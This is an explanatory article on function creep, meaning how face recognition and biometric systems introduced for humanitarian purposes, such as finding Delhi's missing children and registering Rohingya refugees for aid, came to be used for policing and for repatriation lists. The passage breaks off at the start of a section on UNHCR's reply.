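# Function creep in AI systems first deployed for humanitarian purposes

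## What function creep is and how it happens

Function creep is the gradual spread of a system or its data to uses beyond its original purpose. The phrase is related to an older military term, "mission creep", which according to *Mission Creep in Newborn Screening and DNA Forensics* probably first appeared in 1993, in connection with humanitarian missions by armed forces in Somalia and elsewhere. General Tony Zinni, who served in Somalia, recalled that the troops thought they had done their job after thirty days but found themselves in mission creep after sixty.

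People now use the term "function creep" mostly when discussing databases, cameras and software. Many of these systems handle biometric data, which are measurements of the body, such as the face, fingerprints or iris, used to recognise a person. Governments, companies and aid agencies have introduced some of them for purposes that few people oppose, such as finding missing children, registering refugees, rescuing people at sea or preventing suicide. Some of the same systems were later used for policing, immigration control, war or profit.

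A system first deployed for humanitarian purposes may face the least scrutiny just when limits on its use would be easiest to write. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms for disaster response, Longo (2026) describes a "moral halo" around technology that its promoters call life-saving. Even if that label is accurate, it can make criticism of the technology look like criticism of the help.

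### What counts as creep

The most careful definition of function creep comes from the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), he defined it as a change that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" and that affects what he calls the "proper activity" of a system for processing data. He noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term, but that nobody had yet written a paper about the concept itself.

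The term "proper activity" means what people take a system to be for, which is much narrower than what it can do. A refugee register could serve as a list of suspects from the day it opens, but its proper activity is still distributing aid, because that is what the agency told the refugees. "Transformative" means a change in kind, so expanding a register of missing children from one city to ten is not function creep. "Imperceptibly" means that the change in kind passes for more of the same. "Contestable" follows from the other two (hence the word "therewith"), because when a system becomes something else without anyone saying so, the people it affects don't get the chance to object that they were entitled to.

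The term "function creep" is plainly a criticism, although nothing in its definition makes the new use wrong. Koops lists the connotations of "creep" as slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness, and people who like a new use of an old system tend to call it innovation. In *TILT seminar*, the announcement of a talk on the article, Koops distinguishes function creep from innovation as a change that has not been sufficiently acknowledged as transformative and has therefore escaped discussion. People who use the term are claiming that what looked like a small step was a large one, and demanding that it now be discussed. The claim can be mistaken, and even when it is correct, discussion may show that the new use is a good one.

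An extension is therefore not function creep if the operator announces the new use, admits that it differs in kind from the old one, and gets approval after a real debate, though opponents can still object to the result. Asking only whether anyone made a decision oversimplifies this distinction. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) reads Koops roughly this way, as describing expansion without an explicit decision, and proposes a separate word, "drift", for a system that keeps its official role but shifts towards one side of it.

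Sweden's surveillance laws suggest that the formal test is too strict. Markus Naarttijärvi traces them in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). A 1973 act allowed preventive phone tapping of foreigners whom Sweden wanted to deport as members of terrorist organisations but could not safely send home, usually three people a year at most. Its drafters called it a serious departure from legal norms, tolerable only because it affected so few people. Two official inquiries in the late 1980s refused to go further. In 2007 a new act gave the security service a wider preventive mandate, which the government defended by arguing that the 1973 rules had already established the idea. In 2012 another act gave access to historical phone records, including past locations, on the basis of usefulness rather than suspicion. Although each change was an explicit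 decision made by statute, Naarttijärvi thinks they may well count as function creep. Koops's wording supports him, because the government presented a change in kind as a continuation, which can keep legislators from understanding what they are voting on.

Function creep also differs from having two purposes from the start. Longo's study is part of STEADFAST, a Dutch research project whose full title refers to drone swarms for "Military and First Responder Operations". People may object to that combination, but using the swarms in war would not be function creep, because the project's title already includes military use. Cases are harder to classify when the second purpose existed at the outset but the public heard only about the first. The proper complaint is then concealment, and the evidence for it is in tenders, budgets and drafts that predate the launch. In several of the best-known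 cases of function creep, people dispute whether the second purpose was there from the start.

Arif Kornweitz, a researcher on AI and humanitarian ethics, objects to the whole concept of function creep. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, he argues that face recognition and similar systems "are built to be repurposed", so creep is how they normally operate, and that treating it as an exception reinforces the belief that someone had the system under control. He also describes a case in which no function changed. The UN World Food Programme, which holds biometric data on people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data analytics company with ties to the intelligence sector. The programme said Palantir had no access to the recipients' data, but Red Crescent workers in Syria still feared that the Assad government would think they were passing information to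 American agencies and retaliate.

Kornweitz is surely right about the engineering, and the Syrian case shows that the mere possibility of a use can endanger people. The concept of function creep is still useful, because if a system is easy to repurpose, a promise not to repurpose it matters more, and it is worth knowing who made the promise and who broke it.

### Five routes

A system or its data can reach a new use in at least five ways.

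1. The same operator finds a new use: Delhi's police bought face recognition to find missing children and later searched for suspects with it.
2. The data pass to another body: details that Rohingya refugees gave when registering for aid in Bangladesh reached the government of Myanmar, which they had fled.
3. Lawmakers widen the law: Sweden's exception for a few deportable foreigners became the precedent for a general power.
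4. The supplier finds new customers: a face recognition company can sell to shopping centres that want to target advertisements, and to employers who want to track their staff.
5. Somebody adds a capability: phone records that in the 1960s listed the numbers dialled from a landline now show where a mobile phone was from minute to minute.

Real cases often combine several of these, but it helps to distinguish them because what moves from one setting to another differs. The Dutch report *Function creep and privacy* distinguishes adding functions to a system from linking its data to a system with another function. In the Rohingya case, the data moved but the software didn't. When a supplier sells its software to new customers, the original data may not go with it. On a strict reading of Koops, such a sale is hardly function creep, since each customer's system does what that customer bought it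 to do. Longo takes a wider view, in which algorithms, datasets, expertise and even procurement models move between humanitarian, policing, border and military settings, so that a system for mapping floods may later support border surveillance. Both readings are defensible, and anyone citing a case that counts as function creep only on the wider reading should say so.

Added capabilities are probably the easiest to miss. Naarttijärvi found that Swedish legislators reused the same analysis of the privacy risk in phone records for decades, almost word for word, while the records became far more revealing. The legal category had not changed, so legislators had no obvious occasion to reassess the risk.

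Bøge and Lauritsen, in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, contrast two explanations of why creep happens. In the determinist one, surveillance technology spreads through society by a logic of its own. The other, which they take from Dahl and Sætnan, gives users' creativity a large role. The five routes listed above fit the second explanation better. Each depends on someone who could have acted differently, whether a police commander, an agency official, a legislator, a sales manager or an engineer, so it is reasonable to ask who decided in each case.

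### How face recognition works

Face recognition comes up repeatedly in these cases, and it is an unusually clear example of how a system's function can change while its software stays the same.

The software first finds the part of a photograph or video frame that contains a face. It then converts the face into a template, a list of numbers that summarises its features. Two photographs of the same person should produce more similar templates than photographs of two different people. The software compares two templates, calculates a similarity score, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold that the operator has chosen.

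Unlocking a phone takes one such comparison, between the face at the screen and the owner's stored template. To identify a stranger, the software runs a one-to-many search, comparing the stranger's face with every entry in a gallery, the stored set of faces that police often call a watchlist. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested one product that two British police forces were using in three ways: on live video of passers-by, still images after an event, and photographs an officer takes of someone in the street.

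A low threshold produces more false matches, in which the software reports that two images show the same person when they do not, while a high one misses more of the people the operator is looking for. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured this trade-off. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, compared video of 401 volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff with a gallery of about 180,000 stored faces. At a threshold of 45, the software picked out 93.8% of the volunteers who were in the gallery, and gave a false alert on 1.2% of walks by volunteers who were not. At 63, it gave no false alerts and found 83.1%. Someone searching for a lost child might sensibly choose the lower setting, since a false match requires only a brief check and a missed match may mean the child is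 not found. When the gallery contains suspects, the same setting leads police to stop people they are not looking for.

To find one missing child, facial recognition software has to process the face of everyone who passes the camera, because nobody can tell whether a passer-by is the child until the software has made a template of their face and compared it with the gallery. If 10,000 people walk past, it processes 10,000 faces, even if the gallery holds a single photograph. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the period covered by BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

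The size of the gallery then determines how many errors to expect. Take an illustrative case with round numbers. Ten thousand people walk past, none of them in the gallery, and the software makes one false match in every million comparisons. (In its tests of one-to-one matching NIST, the US standards institute, fixes the rate at one in a million or one in 100,000, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* explains.) With a gallery of 2,000 missing children:

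10,000 faces × 2,000 entries = 20 million comparisons, or about 20 false matches.

Now somebody replaces the children with 200,000 suspects:

10,000 faces × 200,000 entries = 2 billion comparisons, or about 2,000 false matches.

The camera, software and threshold are the same as before. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the formula behind the arithmetic. If *f* is the chance of a false match in one comparison and *N* is the number of gallery entries, the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. This is close to *N* × *f* when that product is small. For the larger gallery the exact figure is about 18%, so the 2,000 false matches would fall on roughly 1,800 people, some of whom would match more than one suspect.

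The example overstates the error rate of current software. The National Physical Laboratory's figures for a threshold of 55 imply about one false match per hundred million comparisons, which would reduce the 20 and the 2,000 to 0.2 and 20. The second figure is still a hundred times the first, but only because both calculations assume that false matches rise in proportion to gallery size. The laboratory tested the large gallery and scaled the results down for smaller ones. NIST warns that a significant minority of algorithms do not scale this way, and that some hold the rate of false alerts steady however large the gallery grows. With those products, a bigger gallery need not produce more errors, though it would still mean that the police were looking for different people.

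The error rate for 20 false matches depends on whether you divide them by the number of people scanned or the number of matches. They are 0.2% of the people who walked past, but if the software also correctly identified one missing child, they are 20 of its 21 matches. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, objects that the Metropolitan Police prefers to quote errors as a share of all faces seen, one in 6,000. In South Wales, the group counts 2,825 false matches among 3,140 alerts, about 90%. These figures come from different forces and deployments, but either force's errors could be calculated both ways, with very different results.

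The errors may also affect some groups more than others. In the laboratory's test at a threshold of 45, Black women set off false alerts on 5% of walks and white men on 0.2%. At thresholds of 55 and above, there were too few false alerts to establish any difference between groups. NIST adds that a group's false matches depend partly on how many of its members are in the gallery. A new gallery can therefore change who is wrongly matched as well as how often.

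All this can happen without a purchase or new code. Replacing one file of photographs with another can transform how a system is used, yet the change is almost imperceptible.

### Purpose limitation and other safeguards

Purpose limitation is the legal rule aimed most directly at function creep. It bars an organisation that collects data for one stated purpose from using them for an incompatible one. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies this rule to personal data and requires the stated purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate".

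The rule depends on the meaning of "incompatible", and Kornweitz points out that it is often unclear what the word excludes or how to decide. He also notes that the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies let them override the rule in the name of national security, which allows police to obtain data from immigration services, for example. The rule also covers only personal data, so a company that sells its software to a new customer without handing over any data has not broken it.

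Fantin and Vogiatzoglou, whom Kornweitz discusses, propose that predictive policing software be designed to pause when a new use may be incompatible with the old one, until a person approves the new use. Kornweitz replies that a pause can also harm people, such as someone who needs data processed to get identity documents. According to Kornweitz, Koops recommends regularly assessing what the system is doing, discussing possible function creep, and requiring those responsible to either justify the change or limit it.

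Purpose limitation is one safeguard among several. A safeguard, in the sense needed here, is anything meant to keep a system to its purpose, and the cases test these kinds:

- laws that name the permitted uses, and courts that can order a use to stop;
- regulators, where they have power over the body concerned;
- contracts, which can bind a supplier or an agency that receives data;
- consent procedures, which mean little if refusing costs a family its food;
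- technical design, such as deleting each passer-by's template once the comparison is done;
- impact assessments, written studies, made before a system is used, of the harm it could do to the people whose data it handles.

Safeguards can also weaken while a system's purpose stays much the same, which Naarttijärvi calls a "safeguard rollback". When Sweden's signals intelligence agency gained access to international cables in 2008, a public outcry led the government to bar the police and the security service from directing the collection. In 2013 both gained that power, on condition that they received no intelligence about matters under criminal investigation. In 2019 a weaker rule on how investigators could use the material replaced that condition, which the government had found impractical. Such changes are technical and attract little attention. They are usually justified on the grounds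 that the safeguard gets in the way, but an effective safeguard would also be expected to restrict what agencies can do.

### How the cases were chosen

Most of the cases that follow began with a publicly stated humanitarian purpose, and each left enough of a record in court files, regulators' decisions, official documents or investigative reporting to compare that purpose with what came later. Choosing cases this way over-represents failures, because a database that becomes a police tool leaves a much larger public record, through lawsuits, leaks and headlines, than one that goes on reuniting families for twenty years. The proportion of bad outcomes among these cases is therefore not an estimate of how likely a humanitarian system is to undergo function creep.

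Cases of function creep that nobody discovered are also missing, which creates some bias in the other direction. Discovery is most likely where there are working courts and a free press. Nobody knows how large either effect is. Systems that kept to their original purpose offer a partial check, because they show whether the safeguards that failed elsewhere were also present there.

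## Delhi: face recognition bought to find missing children

Delhi's police bought face recognition software in early March 2018 to match photographs of lost and found children. The Delhi High Court had authorised them, in Sadhan Haldar v NCT of Delhi, to obtain the technology to trace missing children and reunite them with their families, according to Panoptic's *Delhi Police*, a case study by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. By the summer of 2026 the same force was scanning crowds of student protesters from a van, and the Supreme Court had agreed to consider whether that was constitutional.

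The original purpose is hard to fault. A lost child may end up in a care home whose staff don't know who the parents are, while the parents' photograph of the child is in a police file elsewhere. Software can compare every child in the homes with every photograph in the files, which no clerk has time to do.

### The 2018 trial

In April 2018 the police tried the software on about 45,000 children in care homes. Press reports at the time said it had recognised 2,930 of them, about 6.5%. The High Court received much worse figures. Panoptic reports that the police put the system's accuracy at 2% in 2018, and that the rate fell below 1% in 2019. That year the Ministry of Women and Child Development reported that the system could not accurately tell boys from girls.

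Panoptic gives these percentages without saying what they are percentages of, so reconciling them with the 2,930 is partly guesswork. The most likely explanation is that "recognised" counted the matches the software proposed, while "accuracy" measured how many of those were correct. If 2% of 2,930 proposed matches were correct, the trial identified about 59 children, and staff had to check about 50 proposed matches to find each one. Another possibility is that 2% was the share of missing children whom the police located. Most of the 2,930 matches could then have been correct, and the percentage could be low because many missing children were not in Delhi's care homes. The police may also have measured recognitions and accuracy at different times and on different photographs.

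If the first reading is correct, the software barely worked, even for a search in which false matches do little harm. The percentages may not apply to police work, because children's faces change quickly as they grow and software that fails on them may do better on adults. The police have also bought other equipment since. Still, the police had reported very poor results to a court before they first used the software at a political rally.

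### Parades, a rally and protests

By December 2019 the police had also used the software at two Independence Day events and one Republic Day event, according to The Free Press Journal's *Delhi Police uses facial recognition software to identify ‘habitual protesters’*, which drew on reporting by the Indian Express. Independence Day falls in August, so the first of these uses probably came about five months after the purchase. This short gap raises the question of whether the police had wider plans from the start. A tender or specification from early 2018 might settle that. Otherwise, the best evidence of the purchase's purpose is the court's approval, which concerned missing children.

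The police first used the software at a political rally on 22 December 2019, according to The Star's *Police use face recognition software as India protests intensify* (2019). Prime Minister Narendra Modi was there to defend a new citizenship law based on religion, which had set off protests across India. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) cites newspaper reports that the police used the software to turn away "miscreants who could raise slogans and banners". They had also begun feeding it footage of the protests to pick out "habitual protesters" and "rowdy elements".

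Keeping an armed man out of a prime minister's rally is ordinary protective policing, but keeping out someone who might unfurl a banner is not, and a parent who gave police a photograph of a lost child in 2018 could hardly have foreseen it. Eastern Eye's *Use of facial recognition in Delhi rally sparks privacy fears* quotes a police spokesman as saying that the force had acted on "credible intelligence inputs about possible disruptions" and had industry-standard checks against misuse of the data. He did not name a law that permitted the use of face recognition at the rally.

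The gallery had also changed. *Explained*, The News Minute's guide to the city's surveillance network, cites a 2019 Indian Express investigation that found the police were searching images of more than 150,000 "history-sheeters" (people the police keep on file as habitual offenders), 2,000 terrorism suspects, and a group of "rabble-rousers and miscreants" compiled from protest footage. Someone who attended one demonstration could therefore be added to the gallery and set off an alert at the next.

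Rajan Bhagat, a deputy commissioner at the police force's Crime Records Office, denied this in The News' *India’s use of facial recognition tech during protests causes stir*, saying that he was "only catching targeted people" and that the police had no data on protesters. This is hard to reconcile with the Indian Express's findings, unless the police considered the people in the third set troublemakers rather than protesters. Nobody outside the force had the access to check.

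### The missing-children case as a legal basis

On 24 January 2020 the Internet Freedom Foundation filed a request under India's Right to Information Act, asking the police what they used face recognition for and under what authority. The police replied on 20 February, citing Sadhan Haldar as their legal authority. According to Panoptic, they said they used it to match similar faces for police investigation.

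Together the two answers make this an unusually clear case of function creep. In terms of Koops's definition, the police presented a change in kind as if the old permission already covered it. The High Court's approval was a safeguard because it named a purpose, but a named purpose restrains a police force only if somebody checks what the force does. The Indian Express, a newspaper, first revealed the use of face recognition at protests almost two years after the purchase. Two months after that report, the police were citing the court's approval as authorisation.

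A few days after that reply, riots broke out in north-east Delhi. Home minister Amit Shah, whose ministry controls the city's police, later told the upper house of Parliament that face recognition had identified more than 1,900 people for inciting violence. This is probably the easiest of the later uses to defend, because rioting is a serious crime and much of it was on video. A legislature might well have permitted face recognition for such investigations, but none had been asked to.

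The number of faces identified is a poor measure of whether the identifications were right. *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?*, an investigation by The Wire, describes the case of a man named Ali. His lawyer, Raman, gathered from the prosecution's statements in court that the police had taken stills from street cameras near the scene and used software to match them with people in private videos. Raman said that the prosecution did not disclose how the matching worked, and that the two sets of footage showed different people. This is the defence's account. But a defendant who doesn't know which software made a match, or at what threshold, has little chance of challenging it, whether or not the match is right.

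### The 2022 order and the camera network

In 2025 the home ministry told a member of Parliament that the system operates under the Delhi Police's own order of 9 June 2022. The order, as quoted by The News Minute, allows the use of face recognition to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals". In July 2022 the police described a narrower practice, saying in reply to another information request that they generally restricted the system to cases of missing persons and heinous crimes, and to identifying dead bodies.

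The order came four years after the police bought the software and more than two years after they had used it on rioters, and it widened the purpose the High Court had approved. It was also a weak safeguard, because the police it was meant to restrain had written it and could presumably rewrite it.

The same reply of July 2022 disclosed that the police treat a similarity score of 80% or more as a positive match. This figure is a threshold on the software's own scale, though some accounts have wrongly called it an accuracy rate. Nobody can say how often a score of 80 is wrong without testing that product.

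In February 2026 Shah opened the latest phase of the Safe City project, a camera network run from a command centre at police headquarters. The police said 2,100 cameras with AI functions were working at the launch. They planned to add 10,000 in the first phase to a network that already included more than 15,000 older cameras. The software detects faces, reads number plates and measures crowd density.

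The number of people in the gallery is unclear. The News Minute collected official and press figures from 2025 onwards that range from 20,000 known criminals to about 350,000 criminal records. A larger gallery tends to produce more false matches from the same crowd. According to a headline in *सेफ सिटी प्रोजेक्ट* (2026), a report in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, the cameras will recognise 50 million faces, more than twice Panoptic's figure for Delhi's population. If that is the size of the gallery and not just the system's capacity, the gallery would have to include many people with no criminal record.

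The government presented Safe City as a policing network, and it may not contain any of the software bought in 2018, so it is not straightforwardly an extension of the missing-children system. On a strict reading, the function creep in Delhi took place between 2018 and 2020, when the police put the missing-children system to new uses under an existing permission. The practice of searching crowds for faces became normal before anyone legislated for it, and it carried over into 2026.

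An impact assessment could have exposed the risks at either stage. According to the Internet Freedom Foundation, the police's replies to information requests show that they did no privacy assessment before introducing face recognition, and nobody has done one for Safe City.

### Jantar Mantar, July 2026

On 20 June 2026 students began a sit-in at Jantar Mantar, a designated protest site in central Delhi, over alleged leaks of the national medical entrance exam. They had police permission. A satirical political group called the Cockroach Janta Party led the protest, which grew to more than 10,000 people. A march to Parliament on 20 July ended in violence. BOOM's *Smile, You're At A Protest* describes police hitting protesters indiscriminately with batons, while NDTV's *Face Scan Done, Cops Now Zero In On Delhi Protesters* describes footage of protesters breaching barricades and attacking officers.

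Mehrotra (2026) reported in *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* that the police put four face recognition units at the site's entrances and exits and linked them to their database. Police sources told Mehrotra that the aim was to stop people with criminal backgrounds from exploiting the protest, and that the system had no access to Aadhaar, India's national identity register. That limit matters because a search of Aadhaar could identify almost anyone in the crowd. A van called Ikshana, with eight cameras on a telescopic mast, also ran live face recognition. According to NDTV, officers also went through recorded footage from 20 to 22 July.

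The police said they had identified 2,873 people with criminal records at the site between 20 and 26 July. Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest* reports that, according to a police court filing, 2,402 matches came from a police database called Crime Kundli and 471 from dossiers. The police linked 92 of the people to more than ten cases each. Neither a match nor a linked case means that a person committed an offence at the protest or that a court had ever convicted them.

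A newspaper then checked 205 of the flagged people, all accused of murder, attempted murder, rape or child sexual offences, according to Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, a summary of the investigation on an exam-coaching site. At least 25 of them were in Delhi prisons when the system placed them at Jantar Mantar. Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) reports the same number.

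Twenty-five out of 205 is 12%, but this is not an estimate of the system's error rate. People accused of murder are more likely to be in prison than most of those on the list, so the proportion of prisoners among all 2,873 is probably lower. But the check could detect only one kind of error. If the software mistook a student for a murder suspect who was out on bail, prison records would not reveal it. The sample therefore contains at least 25 errors. Twenty-one of the 25 flags date from 25 July, perhaps because of a fault that day, or only because the police made many matches then.

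### The petition and the police reply

A. A. Rahim, a member of the upper house for the Communist Party of India (Marxist), challenged the scanning in the Supreme Court on 28 July. *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (Rahim, 2026) asks the court to stop the police from using face recognition on peaceful assemblies until a statute authorises it. Failing that, he asks for an impact assessment before every deployment. He also wants the police to disclose which databases they searched and at what threshold, and to let people who were there find out what data the police hold on them and apply to have it deleted.

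Rahim also alleges that officers wore smart glasses that could recognise faces, took fingerprints at random with a mobile app, filmed protesters on personal phones and threatened to send the pictures to their parents and colleges. He says there were no signs telling people that the police were scanning them. Aishe Ghosh, a former student union president, has made similar allegations about filming and threats in a separate petition to the Delhi High Court. Tushar Mehta, the solicitor general, who represents the police, called Ghosh's case "luxury litigation" and told the court that the police routinely record protests at Jantar Mantar and that hundreds of protesters post their own videos.

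The police answered Rahim's allegations in an affidavit in mid-August, and their defence rests on three assurances.

The first is that the system looks only for serious offenders. According to Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*, the police say it holds details only of people accused of serious offences, not petty ones such as traffic violations. Their own figures make this doubtful. News Arena's *Police identifies 2,873 with criminal history at CJP protest* (2026) reports that 989 of those identified had records of serious crimes such as murder, rape and kidnapping. The affidavit lists the other 1,884, almost two thirds, under miscellaneous provisions of the criminal codes and special laws. Some of those offences may be grave. But according to Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’*, the police also promised that investigators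 would examine only those among the 2,873 who had serious records, which would be unnecessary if everyone on the list had one.

The police also say that a match is only a lead, and that officers check in the field whether the person was really present before taking any action. This is a safeguard if they do it. It should clear the 25 prisoners, who were in prison at the time, but it would be less help to someone who was at home alone that afternoon. Civilsdaily notes that the police have set no standard or deadline for the checks, and that further verification was still pending when they gave the court their total. Checking individuals later also does not undo the effect of the total. By 24 July a newspaper had reported in a headline that the police had identified 2,500 people with criminal records at the protest, which could discredit the students even if many of the matches were wrong.

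Finally, the police told the court that the system does not "automatically capture, create, generate or maintain profiles" of every person present. This may be true of what they store, but the software still has to process every face in the footage, including those of peaceful protesters. Rahim cites a press report in which a senior officer said that the police were following no retention guidelines during the protests and that recordings might stay on their systems indefinitely. If so, the police could search the same crowd again later against a different gallery.

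### The Puttaswamy test

Rahim's constitutional argument rests on Justice K. S. Puttaswamy v Union of India, the 2017 judgment in which the Supreme Court treated privacy as a fundamental right under Article 21 of the constitution. The state may intrude on privacy only if the intrusion has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate, which includes using the least restrictive means that would work. Panoptic adds that the judgment also requires procedural safeguards against abuse and an independent institution to apply them.

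The weakest part of the police's case is its legal basis. India has no statute on face recognition, and Rahim argues that a police order is not the kind of law the judgment requires. The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act of 2022 lets the police take measurements from people who have been convicted or arrested, and from a few other groups, but not from members of the public at a lawful assembly. The police reply that they hold the biometric data in their records under statutory provisions, but this addresses only the stored data. A statute may well cover the stored face of a man arrested for robbery without giving the police power to make a template of a student walking past the camera.

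The police have a better case on their aim, since preventing a repeat of the violence on 20 July is a legitimate reason to act. It is harder to say whether they needed to scan everyone. Rahim points out that they already had barricades, entry checks, riot police and ordinary video. The police could answer that none of these would pick out a wanted man in a crowd. A court judging that answer would need to know how many wanted people the system found, which is a much narrower category than people with records.

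India's data protection act of 2023 recognises purpose limitation, but it grants state agencies wide exemptions for law enforcement. The rule is therefore weakest when police use face recognition on protesters in Delhi.

### The Supreme Court's proceedings

On 13 August 2026 the court agreed to hear Rahim's petition and joined it to other cases about the protest, as The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026) reports. It also formally asked the central government and the police commissioner to respond. Five days later it said it would set up a committee to examine the alleged police excesses.

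On 1 September, the court quashed all the criminal cases arising from the students' protests but allowed the government to proceed against the 2,873. The order was a relief for most of the protesters, but it also gave legal weight to a face-recognition list before the court had decided whether producing the list was lawful. Three days later, news came out that the list included prisoners.

On 3 November the court issued notice on a plea against facial surveillance at designated protest sites (Jain, 2026, *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?*). This appears to be a different petition from Rahim's, since Jain's report is filed under protests against the chief election commissioner. The main legal question was therefore still open almost seven years after the police first scanned a political rally. Constitutional review can produce rules for the future, but in Delhi it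 came too late to keep the missing-children system to its original purpose.

At the November hearing, Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked what counts as a reasonable expectation of privacy in a public place. If people who gather in a public square can expect no privacy there, scanning their faces may not count as an intrusion, and the lack of a statute would matter much less. Rahim argues that the right covers the biometric data in a face even when the face is on public view. A passer-by at Jantar Mantar could see a protester's face but could not have compared it with several hundred thousand police records.

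## Rohingya refugees: registration for aid and the data sent to Myanmar

In June 2018 UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, and the government of Bangladesh began registering Rohingya refugees for identity cards that they needed to get food, health care and other aid. Bangladesh has since sent data on about 829,000 Rohingya to Myanmar, the country they had fled. The data passed from an aid agency to the host government and then to Myanmar's government, whereas in Delhi a single police force found new uses for its own system.

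The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine, a state in western Myanmar. Myanmar does not count them among its 135 recognised ethnic groups and effectively denies them citizenship. In August 2017 its army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. When registration began ten months later, the refugees already knew what they had escaped. On 19 November 2026, years after their data was sent to Myanmar, the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide (ABC News, *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide*, 2026).

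### The joint registration

Bangladesh had registered the new arrivals in 2017, while UNHCR helped to count families. In 2018 the government asked UNHCR to join an exercise that would link the two sets of records, according to an investigation Human Rights Watch published in June 2021. Staff took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs, and asked about relatives and places of origin. UNHCR shared much of this with the government, which issued a "Smart Card" to every refugee over 12. The card offered some protection, because UNHCR had persuaded the government to include a written commitment that the holder should not be forcibly returned.

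The modest purpose of automated matching in such a system is to ensure that each person is registered only once. When someone enrols, the software compares their fingerprints and irises with all those already stored. A match suggests that the person is already registered and may be trying to collect a second ration. Later, when a family comes for aid, a single comparison can confirm that the person at the counter is the person on file.

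A photograph alone would not be enough to find duplicates. Checking 830,000 people against one another takes about 344 billion comparisons. At one false match per million comparisons, the illustrative rate used earlier for a street camera, about 344,000 pairs of different people would look like duplicates. Fingerprints and irises together distinguish people far better, which is presumably why UNHCR collects ten fingerprints and two iris scans, as listed in its *Privacy Notice* for Rohingya refugees.

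None of this software went to Myanmar. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that the lists Bangladesh submitted from 2019 onwards contained analog versions of the registration data, such as non-digital images of thumbprints. A government could have compiled a similar list with paper forms and enough clerks. UNHCR says it considered the format of the data when it assessed the risks, so the analog copies may have been meant as a safeguard, but they offered little protection. Anyone with a scanner can turn a printed thumbprint back into a digital file, and people can read a name, a village and a list of relatives without software.

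### Two purposes from the start

Plans to use refugees' data for repatriation came before the joint registration. In November 2017 Bangladesh and Myanmar agreed that Bangladesh would vet refugees before Myanmar decided who was eligible to return. Under a further agreement between them, data from UN agencies "may be used for reference". UNHCR signed its own data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh in January 2018. According to an independent evaluation that UNHCR published in December 2018, the lists for Myanmar would need more detail about families and places of origin than Bangladesh had collected in its first registration.

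The transfer is an awkward example of function creep because both governments had planned the second use of the aid register before enrolment began. But most of the refugees whom Human Rights Watch interviewed thought the register was only for aid. The better complaint is therefore that the second use was concealed from refugees, and whether that complaint is justified depends on what UNHCR told them.

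UNHCR's public statements were, at best, confusing. In September 2018 a UNHCR registration officer told listeners to a Rohingya radio show that there "isn't any association" between the Smart Card and repatriation. The officer did say that Bangladesh would tell Myanmar who people were and which village they came from, but not that it would also send photographs and thumbprints, or that Myanmar would use the data to decide who could return. In November, when refugees were protesting against the registration, a UNHCR official told Reuters that it was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR later complained that Reuters had quoted the official selectively, and said its staff had consistently distinguished between checking whether someone was eligible to return and actually moving them. That distinction is real, but the official's words gave refugees little reason to suspect that their data might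 go to Myanmar at all.

### What Human Rights Watch found

Between September 2020 and March 2021, Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees about their registration. It also spoke to 20 aid workers, analysts, activists, journalists and lawyers who had taken part in the registration or observed it.

Of the 24 refugees, 23 said that staff had told them to register for the Smart Card and had not mentioned Myanmar when taking their data. Three of these learned afterwards that the data might be used for repatriation. The refugees did not remember a consent form. They had answered questions from an officer typing at a computer and left with a printed receipt in English only. A box at the top, marked yes or no, showed whether UNHCR's data on them could be shared with Myanmar's government. One man, among only three interviewees who could read English, read his receipt on the way back to his tent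 and found the box marked "yes", though nobody had asked him.

Human Rights Watch also found that UNHCR had not carried out the data protection impact assessment that its own policy required before an arrangement of this kind. Staff said they had done several risk assessments but not a "full-fledged" one. The assessments covered consent, limits on data use and the benefits of the right to return. They apparently did not cover Bangladesh's history of forcing Rohingya back to Myanmar, which it had done in the 1970s and 1990s with UNHCR's tacit acceptance. A former senior UNHCR employee said that the agency generally did not conduct full assessments.

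By early 2021 Bangladesh had submitted at least 830,000 names to Myanmar, which had accepted about 42,000 of those people as eligible to return. They included 21 of the interviewees, all of whom said they had left their huts and hidden in other camps when they found out.

Human Rights Watch interviewed only 24 of more than 800,000 refugees, and the sample was not random. Myanmar had by then accepted roughly one in twenty of the names on the lists, but it had accepted 21 of the 24 interviewees, so Human Rights Watch evidently looked for people whom the lists had already affected. The interviewees were also recalling conversations from two years earlier. UNHCR's registration cannot account for all 21 cases. Human Rights Watch traces 12 of them to lists from 2019, which used UNHCR's data. The other nine people were probably on earlier lists, drawn from the Bangladeshi government's own registration.

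The interviews therefore cannot show how often staff failed to ask for consent, but they do support Human Rights Watch's narrower claim that UNHCR failed to obtain informed consent "in some cases". Two of the most damaging findings don't depend on anyone's memory, because the receipt exists and UNHCR confirmed that it had done no full impact assessment.

### UNHCR's reply

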